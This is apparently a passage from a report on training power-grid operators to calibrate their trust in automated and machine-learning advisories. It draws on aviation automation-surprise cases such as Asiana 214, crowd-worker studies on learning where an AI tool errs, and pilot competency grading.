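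It is less certain whether knowing a tool's error rate offsets the effect of seeing a vivid failure. Participants who had watched the airline model at work still expected it to rank about 15 states perfectly. The utility may also not know the error rate. If a new tool has made no errors in n independent advisories, its error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/n. After 500 faultless advisories the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, slightly above the 0.5 per cent at which checking breaks even in the example above. The instructor should give trainees that upper limit instead of telling them that the tool has never failed.

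A course can also mix successes with failures, but the order matters. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses lost trust sharply after the first wrong one, and their trust ended slightly below where it had started. Students who met an early failure kept checking while their trust recovered, so it seems sensible to stage the failure early and follow it with many correct advisories. Nobody has tested this order as a course. It may not be enough for forecasts, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned a model they had just seen outperform them.

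Explaining the failure has more direct support. It prevented the general distrust in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments, and it helped restore trust in *When Robots Say No* (2025) after a robot broke it. By the end, trust averaged 7.89 among participants who received an explanation, close to its earlier level, and 6.21 among the others. But a good explanation can make people too forgiving of a bad tool. If the instructor says the tool failed because its model still contained a line that was out of service, trainees also need to hear how often that happens and how to spot it. They can then check the model after a line outage and trust the tool more at other times.

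### Testing for disuse

Assessors who test trainees only on wrong advisories cannot tell good judgement from blanket suspicion, because a trainee who rejects everything gets full marks. A test also needs correct advisories, including some that look odd at first, and separate scores for the share of wrong advisories the trainee followed and the share of correct ones the trainee rejected. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both errors in cadets at the United States Military Academy and in the general public. The rate of failing to follow correct advice was about 45 per cent in one group and 44 per cent in the other, significantly higher in both than the rate of accepting wrong advice. Some of these people may have been sure of a wrong answer, so these rates do not measure dislike of software.

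The two scores should be weighted by how often each kind of advisory occurs in service. In a test with four wrong advisories and 16 correct ones, Ana might reject all four wrong ones but also six correct ones, while Ben follows one wrong advisory and rejects one correct one. If following a wrong advisory loses 500 minutes and rejecting a correct one loses 50, Ana loses 300 minutes in the test and Ben loses 550, so Ana looks better. But if both make errors at the same rates over 1,000 advisories in service, of which ten are wrong, Ana loses about 18,600 minutes and Ben about 4,300.

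A questionnaire is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues found in *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* that after people experienced low reliability, their perception of the automation's reliability diverged from how often they accepted its advice. A test with only four wrong advisories cannot reliably grade one person, but a training department could pool all trainees' scores and compare them with scores from before the course. If trainees catch more wrong advisories afterwards but also reject many more correct ones, the course has made them too distrustful.

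## Teaching where a machine-learning tool works and where it fails

Telling trainees a tool's real error rate helps correct the impression that staged failures leave, but a machine-learning tool rarely has the same error rate in all conditions. It may be almost always right on a calm weekday and wrong two times in five during an ice storm. Operators who know which conditions make it weak can save their checks for those conditions. People can learn such limits when they are simple, although most of the evidence comes from crowd workers who judged pictures or answered quiz questions.

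### Errors that collect in rare conditions

An engineer who writes a rule-based tool decides in advance what it does in each case. When it errs, someone can usually trace the error to a rule or an input, such as the out-of-date network model that misled the Midwest ISO in 2003. A machine-learning tool has no such rules. Engineers adjust it until its outputs match the known answers to past cases as often as possible. Rare conditions contribute little to that fit, so the tool can do badly on them with hardly any effect on its overall score. It also produces an answer even when conditions resemble nothing in its data. An engineer can find many of a rule-based tool's weak spots by reading the rules, but those of a machine-learning tool have to be measured.

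A hypothetical tool diagnoses why lines trip. Its training data contain thousands of single trips in fair weather but very few storms in which several lines trip within minutes. A utility scores 1,000 of the tool's diagnoses.

| Conditions | Advisories | Correct | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 99% | 9.5 |
| Storm | 50 | 59% | 20.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 97% | 30 |

The tool's advisories are 97 per cent accurate overall but much less accurate during storms, which account for 5 per cent of the advisories and about two-thirds of the errors.

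The previous section's rule for when a check is worth the time can be used to estimate how much an operator gains from knowing where the tool fails. Suppose again that a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, but that a wrong diagnosis loses only 100 minutes. Checking then saves time on average only if the error rate is above 2.5 per cent. An operator who knows only the overall error rate of 3 per cent will check all 1,000 advisories, spending 2,000 minutes to avoid losing 2,400, a net gain of 400 minutes. An operator who knows that the error rate is higher in storms will check only the 50 storm advisories, spending 100 minutes to avoid losing 1,640, a net gain of 1,540 minutes.

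Many machine-learning tools display a confidence figure beside each advisory, but operators cannot always rely on it. Confidence figures are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the advisories marked 90 per cent are right. A tool that marked all 1,000 diagnoses 97 per cent would be calibrated overall but would overstate its accuracy in storms by 38 percentage points. Engineers can adjust confidence figures to match past results, but they have few results for rare conditions.

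### Telling people where the tool is weak

The cheapest training is a briefing on the conditions in which the tool does badly. For more than 20 years, researchers have studied automation whose reliability varies with the situation. *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) examined how this variation affects where people look and whether they notice failures. *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) tested a briefing with air traffic controllers, whose work is closer to a grid operator's than most tasks in this research.

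The controllers watched simulated traffic for aircraft on conflicting courses. Their tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable when certain aircraft left their flight plans, and Masalonis told one group this beforehand. The informed controllers appropriately trusted the tool less in those scenarios, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more of the real conflicts but also more that did not exist, so the briefing seems to have made them more willing to report a conflict but no better at recognising one. They were also more inclined to accept the tool's judgements without question, which was usually right.

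In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) had sixteen volunteers at a research centre of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reroute aircraft around severe weather with software that recommended routes. None had experience with such tools. Half were also taught how the software arrived at its recommendations and when to trust them. The volunteers with this extra training did better when the workload was high. When it was low, both groups did about equally well, probably because everyone had time to compare the routes.

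That is encouraging for the grid, where a storm can overload the operator and push the tool outside its operating range at once. But each half had only eight people, all novices, and the professional controllers in the earlier experiment gained nothing overall.

### Limits that people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied which kinds of limits in an AI tool people can work out for themselves. They hired crowd workers, 25 for each condition, to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labels objects on an assembly line as defective or sound. A worker who accepted Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button to compute the answer, for no gain or loss. Workers could not tell by looking whether an object was defective, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin erred.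 Accepting a label made money on average only when Marvin's chance of being right was above 80 per cent.

On average, workers got better with practice. For one worker, Marvin was wrong on every small circle. The worker first learned not to trust it on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to learn that colour made no difference. Workers earned less when Marvin's errors fell into two groups, such as red squares and small circles, than when they fell into one. Earnings also tended to be lower when the objects had more visible features.

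Noise hurt performance more. Workers still improved when Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects in its weak region. But when it failed on 85 per cent of those and 15 per cent of all other objects, the share of workers making the correct choice stayed close to half. Someone who knew the rule would have been right about 85 per cent of the time and made a profit, because accepting a label outside the weak region earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers, so the full group presumably did worse.

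No rule can perfectly separate the cases a real tool gets right from those it gets wrong. The hypothetical diagnostic tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions and 41 per cent of the time in storms. Its errors in ordinary conditions are rarer than Marvin's, which should make the pattern easier to see. But only 50 in 1,000 advisories would come during storms, and operators might not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right. That is a strong reason to teach them the tool's limits rather than let them learn from experience. It is not known how many exceptions a rule can have before teaching it stops helping. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

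### From validation data to a classroom exercise

A course on the operating envelope has four steps.

1. Analysts run the tool on validation data, which are cases with known answers that engineers kept out of its training, and look for conditions in which errors are common.
2. They describe each of these error regions in terms that an operator can observe at the console.
3. Trainees sort real cases into those where they would accept the advisory and those where they would check it, and then see the right answers.
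4. The instructor tests them on new cases.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the first two steps. They recorded how well people did a task alone and when those people chose to use an AI tool. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people would have done better by changing that choice. This method compares the tool's performance with the person's. If operators working alone diagnosed only half of storm trips correctly, they would do worse by ignoring a tool that gets 59 per cent right. Operators can use the tool's error rates to decide where to check, but a utility also needs to know how accurate its operators are without the tool before it tells them to override it.

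A language model then drafted a description of each group and revised it using counterexamples, such as cases outside the group that fitted the draft. For a set of pictures that all contained an apple, the method produced "fruit" without examples from outside the set and "apple" with them. An analyst can do the same by hand. If the first draft is "storms", but the tool works well in wind and fails only when several lines trip at once, the description should include the trips.

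The operator also has to be able to recognise the condition before knowing the answer. Mozannar and colleagues gave participants a card showing that a tool for spotting traffic lights was 62 per cent accurate on images with one to four lights and 86 per cent accurate on images with none. But the task was to decide whether an image contained a traffic light, so participants couldn't tell which figure applied until they had solved it.

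A rough description can be good enough. Suppose operators cannot tell exactly which advisories belong to the hypothetical tool's storm group, but they can see when a storm warning is in force, and the warnings cover all 50 storm advisories plus 30 ordinary ones. Checking all 80 brings a net gain of 1,504 minutes, only 36 less than checking just the 50 storm advisories. Marvin's workers coped badly with complicated limits, so the simple rule is the better choice despite the slightly smaller gain.

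#### What the sorting exercise achieves

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested this kind of exercise on crowd workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers could hand any question to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. A group of 50 first practised on nine examples. For each one, they answered the question, saw the right answer and the AI's answer, compared two similar cases that called for opposite choices, and wrote a rule for when to use the AI.

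Only 25 of the 50 wrote the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad (such as trusting the AI on people in general instead of on musicians), too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Another 50 workers saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI but no contrasting cases, and 14 of them wrote the right rules.

The exercise did not raise the average score, which was 58.2 out of 100 for the taught workers and 57.6 for an untaught group. The comparison put the taught workers at a disadvantage, because only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding. Taught workers who wrote the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who did not, but people who grasp a rule quickly may also be better at answering questions. An instructor could read the workers' rules and correct the wrong ones on the spot, which was not done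 in the experiment.

The 2023 experiments taught people rules that the algorithm had already described in words. One set of tasks used blurred road images that might contain a traffic light, with 50 people in each condition. The other set used multiple-choice exam questions.

| Percentage correct | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
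| Person with tool, untaught | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with tool, taught | 82.6 | 74.4 |

Teaching helped with the traffic lights but made no difference on the exam questions. The taught group also used the tool's answer on more images (25.5 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent), so learning where a tool fails need not lead to disuse. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that teaching had little to add on the exam questions because the tool was so much better than the people and its explanations often indicated uncertainty. If so, a course on the operating envelope will help most where operator and tool are about equally good but err on different cases. The evidence from the traffic lights is modest. The improvement only just reached statistical significance, and people taught with error regions from a rival algorithm scored 80.4 per cent, too close to 82.6 per cent to tell the two methods apart.

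#### A version for grid operators

*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a sorting exercise for the grid designed by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. Trainees study some of the data behind a particular tool, including false positives, "near neighbors" and exemplar data. They contrast, sort and annotate the cases that the tool classified correctly and those it got wrong, to learn how it performs. The near neighbors presumably resemble the errors, which would give them the same purpose as the contrasting cases in the Wikipedia experiment. Fallon reports no results for the exercise.

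In this design, trainees sort the data that engineers used to train the tool, and a tool usually performs better on its training data than on new data. Mozannar and colleagues kept the two kinds of data separate to avoid overestimating their tool. Trainees who sort training data may see too few errors and may miss the kinds that occur only under new conditions. Validation cases from the utility's own grid would serve them better.

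The final test should include conditions that the course never covered. In the Wikipedia experiment, the nine examples left out two topics. When taught workers handed questions to the AI, they scored about eight points lower on those topics than on familiar ones, though the difference could be due to chance. A grid instructor can teach trainees that any condition without data lies outside the operating envelope. A trainee who checks a diagnosis because nobody has tried the tool with four lines out should get full marks, even if the diagnosis turns out to be right.

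### Whether general AI literacy is enough

A utility with several tools might prefer one general course on AI. PNNL's literacy training covers AI fundamentals and how to evaluate a model's performance, data and robustness. Fallon notes that the training can be general or specific to a tool. The best evidence on general courses comes from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians, while the other half had access to recommendations without errors. About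 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed advice on three of their six cases averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a margin of about six points either way. If the flawed advice did not affect the second group's scores on the three cases with sound advice, its scores on the other three must have been about 28 points lower than the first group's.

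The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of that difference may come from the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may well have helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive AI literacy training. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to errors after 20 hours of general training. They had learned that language models can be wrong, but had no information about which of the six cases to doubt.

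A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, supplied that information. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians again diagnosed six cases, three of which came with flawed advice. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green rating derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the benchmark figure, and it did not test classroom teaching, since both appeared on the screen during the task. It does suggest that people with general training can still benefit from specific information.

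Professional experience only partly replaces teaching operators where a tool fails. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. Certified grid operators may also resist bad advice better than students do, but many of them would probably still follow it.

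### What the vendor has to disclose

A training department cannot build such a course from a sales brochure with a single accuracy figure. It needs the following from the vendor:

- **The origin of the training data**, including the region, the years and the number of cases from each rare condition. The card in the traffic-light experiment named New York and the San Francisco Bay Area as its sources, which would be enough to make a driver in the Alps cautious.
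- **Error rates for each condition**, measured on validation data, with separate figures for false alerts, misses and wrong diagnoses. The number of cases matters as well. If a tool gets 59 per cent of 50 storm cases right, its true accuracy in storms could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 73 per cent.
- **The accuracy of the confidence figures in each condition**, since a good average can hide storms here too.
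- **Individual validation cases**, right and wrong, with the inputs, the tool's output and the correct answer. Without these there is nothing to sort.
- **The software version** that produced all of the above, because retraining can move the envelope.

If the vendor refuses, the utility can run the tool on archived data, or alongside live operations without showing operators the output. It can then score the results. This works best for diagnoses, because repair crews often find the true cause. Recommended actions are harder to score, because engineers have to simulate what would have happened if the operator had followed the advice.

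A tool's error rate in rare conditions takes a long time to establish. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, the hypothetical tool would need 120 correct storm diagnoses in a row to show that its error rate in storms is below 2.5 per cent, the level at which checking stops being worthwhile. At 50 storm advisories a year, that would take almost two and a half years. Until then, storms lie outside the envelope, and operators should check every diagnosis the tool gives during a storm.

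## Automation surprises and the operator's mental model of the software

An operator can know how often a tool is right and still misjudge what it will do next. Much control software has modes, which are settings that change how it responds to the same situation. Some of it changes mode without a command. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Most research on these surprises comes from airliner cockpits. It explains well how they arise, but there is much less evidence on which training prevents them.

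### How a surprise develops

Pilots who describe an automation surprise tend to ask what the automation is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected these questions from pilots and earlier research. To answer them, an operator needs a mental model, a working idea of what the system does and why.

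According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction and gives weak feedback about what it is doing, and the user's mental model of it has gaps. The combination matters because a mode that changes by itself does little harm if a clear signal marks the change, and a faint signal may be enough for an operator who expects the change and looks for it.

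Software can change mode in response to a sensor reading or because it treats an input meant for one purpose as a command for another. On some Boeing 737s, a single wrong reading of the height above ground could make the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, cut power for touchdown while the aircraft was still on approach. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2014) required airlines to replace the computers responsible, a fix that did not require pilots to know about the fault.

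Cockpits show the current mode as a short text label. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." Crews generally discovered a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flew through the altitude where they expected it to level off. By then they could have little time to recover. A grid operator might likewise not notice that a tool had changed mode until a line's flow moved the wrong way.

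People may not notice gaps in their mental models, because a simplified model usually gives the right answer. Training can leave such gaps. Instructors told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the others on the job, or relied on "recipes", fixed sequences of steps for common tasks. A pilot with a good recipe can operate the system for months without being able to explain why the recipe works.

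When an operator acts on a mistaken belief about the current mode, researchers call it a mode error. The belief itself is mode confusion.

### How often pilots are surprised

Woods and Sarter used surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, and found that these breakdowns occurred occasionally in service, usually without serious consequences. Their summary does not include the share of pilots who had each gap. A 2012 study reported by Flight Safety Foundation gives a rough idea of how much pilots learn after the course. Sixty per cent of the participants did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the line for about three months. They estimated that 42 per cent of their learning about it came from that experience. However, comfort is a poor measure of understanding, because a pilot who has not noticed a gap in their knowledge may still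 feel comfortable.

The best figures on how often surprises occur come from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The pilots each experienced about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, or at most about one such case per pilot every three years. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex flight control modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

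De Boer and Hurts attribute surprises to the complexity of the system and its interface rather than to cognitive errors. A companion paper, *Models of Automation surprise*, also found that the data fitted well with a model in which people make sense of events together with their equipment. Both papers rely on pilots' reports of their own surprises. Pilots cannot report wrong beliefs about the automation that they never discovered, so the number of wrong beliefs must be higher than the number of surprises.

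The undercount could be greater on the grid than in aviation. A pilot can see within seconds that an aircraft has failed to level off, but a grid operator might accept a dozen reasonable-looking recommendations without noticing that the software had started to optimise for something else.

### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 passengers and crew were seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, traced part of the cause to mode confusion. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) and its investigators' later accounts give this sequence:

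1. The aircraft was too high on its approach. The pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that climbs or descends to a preset altitude, because he wanted to descend faster. Less than a minute earlier he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the autopilot began to climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The word appeared in green on the pilots' displays, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.
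3. He lowered the nose. The instructor beside him switched the two flight directors, which display steering guidance, but never had both off at once. If he had, the autothrottle would have changed mode again and maintained the approach speed of 137 knots.
4. At 500 feet the speed was exactly 137 knots, but the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Under the airline's rules the crew should have abandoned the landing.
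5. The speed kept falling. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but began to climb away only below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to respond.

Cox writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds. One of the crew pushed them forward 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots.

#### What the crew believed

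The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers by hand. He also relied on "wake-up", a protection that engages the autothrottle when the speed falls too low but does not work in HOLD mode. All three pilots later told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage and maintain the selected speed.

That belief helps explain why nobody watched the speed. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The crew made an omission error, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003.

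A better mental model was one of several things that might have saved the flight. Cox pointed out that the crew could see the runway and had several indications that they were low and slow, so they could have added power without understanding why the autothrottle had stopped. The NTSB also criticised the crew's management of the descent, the pilot's limited training in visual approaches and the supervision by the instructor, who was on his first flight in that role.

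#### What the board said about training and design

The crew's training had helped create the false belief. Cox found that Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, the airline's slides left it out, and the simulator exercise showed wake-up working but never showed HOLD preventing it. Many other 777 pilots the investigators interviewed did not know about the exception either. Board member Robert Sumwalt said the pilot's training "may have misled him", AOPA reported.

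One instructor had encountered the exception several times and told his students about it, including the pilot who later flew the accident approach. The warning did not give that pilot an accurate mental model. A single case proves little, but it is consistent with the Berlin experiments in which students who had only heard that an aid could miss faults usually overlooked the first fault it missed.

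In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require better training on the autothrottle's logic and a demonstration of when low-speed protection is absent. It did not prescribe a proven method for teaching crews how automated systems work, but asked for an expert panel to identify the most effective ones.

The board also asked for a review of how the 777 controls airspeed, and for requirements for an alert based on height as well as speed. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained speed even in HOLD, and KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. In Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, Cox said that low-speed protection that worked in HOLD would probably have increased thrust 20 seconds before impact, which "may have prevented the accident."

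### Exercises for a grid tool with modes

A hypothetical tool recommends changes in generation. It normally looks for the cheapest output that keeps every line within its limit. If a line exceeds its limit, the tool switches to relieving the overload, and it returns to minimising cost only after every line has stayed below 90 per cent of its limit for ten minutes. When an operator changes a power plant's output by hand, the tool leaves that plant out of its recommendations until the operator hands it back. This last rule resembles HOLD, because an input meant to correct one thing also switches off help the operator may be counting on.

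A remedial action scheme poses a similar problem. It automatically detects a set combination of conditions and acts, for example by disconnecting a power plant when a line trips. It does not wait for the operator's approval, so it does not produce advisories in the usual sense, but the operator still has to know whether it is armed. An operator who wrongly believes it is armed will wait for it to act when it won't. The operator may also forget that it is armed and reduce generation just as the scheme disconnects a plant, correcting the same problem twice.

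#### Teaching the logic

The instructor explains what each mode does, what triggers it, what ends it and what stops working while it is active. Trainees then draw a diagram of the modes from memory, including the conditions for moving between them. For the remedial action scheme, they list everything that arms, triggers or disarms it. The drawing matters because a trainee who seemed to follow a slide about an exception may still leave it out of the diagram.

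Modest evidence supports teaching how a tool works. In the FAA rerouting experiment, volunteers who learned this did better under high workload, though they had also learned when to trust the tool. Their training did not include drawing modes from memory.

#### Free exploration

In free exploration, trainees use the tool on a simulator without a set procedure and see what each input does. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots needed more chances to do this. According to an FAA design standard, people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively. These are reasons to try exploration, but Woods and Sarter report no experiment comparing it with other training.

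People exploring on their own will mostly test the cases they think of, which leaves out the gaps they don't know about. The instructor can narrow the search by asking trainees to make the remedial action scheme disarm in as many ways as they can, or to find an action that makes the tool stop recommending changes at a particular plant. Trainees then compare their findings with the engineer's list.

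#### Predicting before observing

In a predict-then-observe exercise, the instructor pauses the simulator just before the tool responds to an event. Trainees write down which mode they think the tool is in, what they expect it to do next and why. The instructor then resumes the simulation and asks anyone who was wrong to revise their reasoning and test it by predicting a second case. The predictions are written down because trainees who only watch the tool can find almost any response sensible afterwards, whereas a written record makes it hard to miss a difference between what they expected and what the tool did.

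| Event | Plausible wrong prediction | What the invented tool does |
|---|---|---|
| A line reaches 102 per cent of its limit, then falls to 95 per cent | It returns to minimising cost | It keeps trying to relieve the line, which has not stayed below 90 per cent for ten minutes |
| An operator sets a plant by hand, and a line that the plant could relieve then overloads | It recommends a change at that plant | It recommends a change elsewhere, or nothing if no other plant can help |
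| The operator hands the plant back while the line is still overloaded | It waits for the next overload | It includes the plant in its recommendations again |

A trainee's reason for a prediction matters as much as the prediction. A trainee might correctly predict that the tool will keep relieving the line at 95 per cent but wrongly believe that it does so until an operator resets it. A second case, in which every line stays below 90 per cent for ten minutes, would expose the mistake.

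An advisory committee came close to recommending this exercise in FAA's *Recommendation 15-11*. It proposed that pilots show they can "correctly select, interpret, and anticipate" modes and respond properly to unexpected ones. The committee relied on incident and flight data showing that pilots often lacked this understanding. It cited no trial of the training and said airlines would have to collect data to verify that it worked. The case for making predictions is therefore based on the reasoning above and the kind of mistake pilots make, not on measured results.

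#### Unpredictable scenarios

The evidence for unpredictable practice is better. In one simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a light twin-engined aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated similar runs in blocks. The other ten started each new pair of runs knowing only that something would fail. For this group, the researchers mixed the order of the failures and varied their timing, the side affected and the wind.

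All the pilots then flew a test in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice was unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice was predictable. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight. Flying skill does not seem to explain the difference, because the two groups handled the aircraft about equally well in separate tests.

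The groups did not differ significantly, however, in another test where the surprise was a faulty airspeed reading, which did not involve the practised principles. Varied practice seems to have helped pilots apply familiar principles to a new situation, but not to handle surprises better in general. The experiment changed unpredictability and variety together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. It also tested pilots soon after about 30 minutes of practice and did not measure the effect months later.

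Pilots in the unpredictable group took longer to identify some of the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged only the practice sessions might have chosen the worse method. Announced tests can also be misleading. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* found that 20 pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure for an aerodynamic stall when the stall was unexpected.

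For the remedial action scheme, an instructor could vary which line trips, how heavily it is loaded and whether the scheme is armed, without telling trainees. Some runs should be uneventful so that trainees do not learn to expect a trick every time. The scheme's rules must stay the same throughout, because trainees are supposed to learn them from the changing cases. The final test could combine familiar rules in a new way, for example with an overload that occurs while one plant is under manual control and the scheme is disarmed.

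This evidence comes from qualified professionals, so it is more relevant to certified operators than most experiments on students. But the pilots practised handling aircraft failures, not changes of software mode, and they flew manually. It is a reasonable guess that the same practice would improve an operator's model of a recommender, and a utility could test this on its own simulator. The next section covers how airlines assess such skills.

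### Tools without mode logic

A machine-learning model may have no modes. Its recommendations can change from one case to the next because many inputs have shifted slightly. An instructor can explain which data the model uses and what engineers trained it to achieve, but cannot draw a diagram of its logic for the trainee to memorise.

Predict-then-observe still has some use with a learned model, but a wrong prediction is harder to interpret. When a trainee mispredicts the invented tool above, one of its written rules explains why. With a learned model, the trainee may have misunderstood it or the model may be wrong, and seeing the output does not show which. The instructor should reveal the correct answer to the grid problem as well as the model's answer, and ask whether the trainee would have accepted the advice. Otherwise the exercise could teach trainees to imitate the model's errors.

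Free exploration is also riskier with a learned model. Operators can work out a written rule from a few trials, but a pattern they infer from a few of a learned model's outputs may fail on the next case. Measured error rates for recognisable conditions, described in the previous section, are a safer basis for deciding when to check an advisory.

Even so, many learned models run inside ordinary software that has modes. A forecasting product might switch to yesterday's values when a weather feed stops, or hide recommendations when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Engineers wrote those rules, so the vendor can disclose them and an instructor can teach them. A trainee who learns that the software hides recommendations at low confidence will not assume that a blank screen means the grid needs no action.

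## Automation management as an assessed competency for airline pilots

Simulator checks for airline pilots have traditionally centred on a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as an engine failure during take-off. A pilot can fly all of them well without showing whether they would notice an autopilot changing mode. Under evidence-based training, instructors also grade how pilots manage the automation during a realistic flight. Utilities could describe and grade good use of automated advisories in the same way, though aviation bodies offer little evidence that the approach makes pilots better.

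### How evidence-based training works

Competency-based training sets a standard of performance and trains people until they reach it. Evidence-based training adds a method for choosing what to practise. Airlines study accidents, incidents, ordinary flights and training results to find the threats that crews most need to handle. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, described the method in its *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013).

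The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives airlines detailed guidance in *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2021). Pilots normally complete two training modules a year, each with two simulator sessions. A module has three phases:

1. **Evaluation.** The crew flies a realistic scenario while the instructor looks for weaknesses.
2. **Manoeuvres training.** The pilots practise critical handling skills.
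3. **Scenario-based training.** The crew works on its weaknesses in further scenarios.

Airlines can group malfunctions that make similar demands on the crew and rehearse one from each group, so they do not have to rehearse every malfunction.

According to EASA's *Appendix to Opinion No 08/2019 (A)* (2019), instructors grade pilots on nine competencies: the eight in ICAO's manual plus application of knowledge. One of the nine is managing the flight path through automation, and another is managing it by hand. The rest include communication, problem-solving and situation awareness.

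### Grading one scenario

Each competency has a list of observable behaviours, which are things an instructor can see or hear a pilot do. The six for automation have barely changed since 2021. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, repeats them almost word for word in *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026). It also gives an example error for most of them, such as failing to notice that the autopilot is in vertical speed mode when it should be levelling off.

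This invented scenario involves that error. A controller clears a crew to descend to 6,000 feet. The autopilot begins to level off, but the pilot flying knocks the vertical speed control while talking to the cabin crew. The autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and keeps descending. The label on the display changes, but neither pilot reads it. At 5,800 feet, with no other aircraft nearby, the other pilot calls out the altitude. The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot, stops the descent at 5,700 feet, climbs back, re-engages the autopilot and reads the new mode aloud.

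| Behaviour (paraphrased) | What the pilot flying did |
|---|---|
| Uses automation that suits the conditions | Chose a suitable mode for the descent |
| Notices deviations from the intended path and acts | Corrected quickly, but only after the other pilot spoke |
| Manages the path for the best operational performance | Nothing worth noting |
| Keeps to the path with automation while handling other tasks | Lost track of the altitude during the conversation |
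| Selects the right level and mode of automation in time | Took over by hand, then re-engaged the autopilot at the right altitude |
| Monitors the automation, including automatic mode changes | Missed the first change, but checked the mode after re-engaging |

The crew of Asiana flight 214 fell short on the last of these behaviours when they missed the word HOLD.

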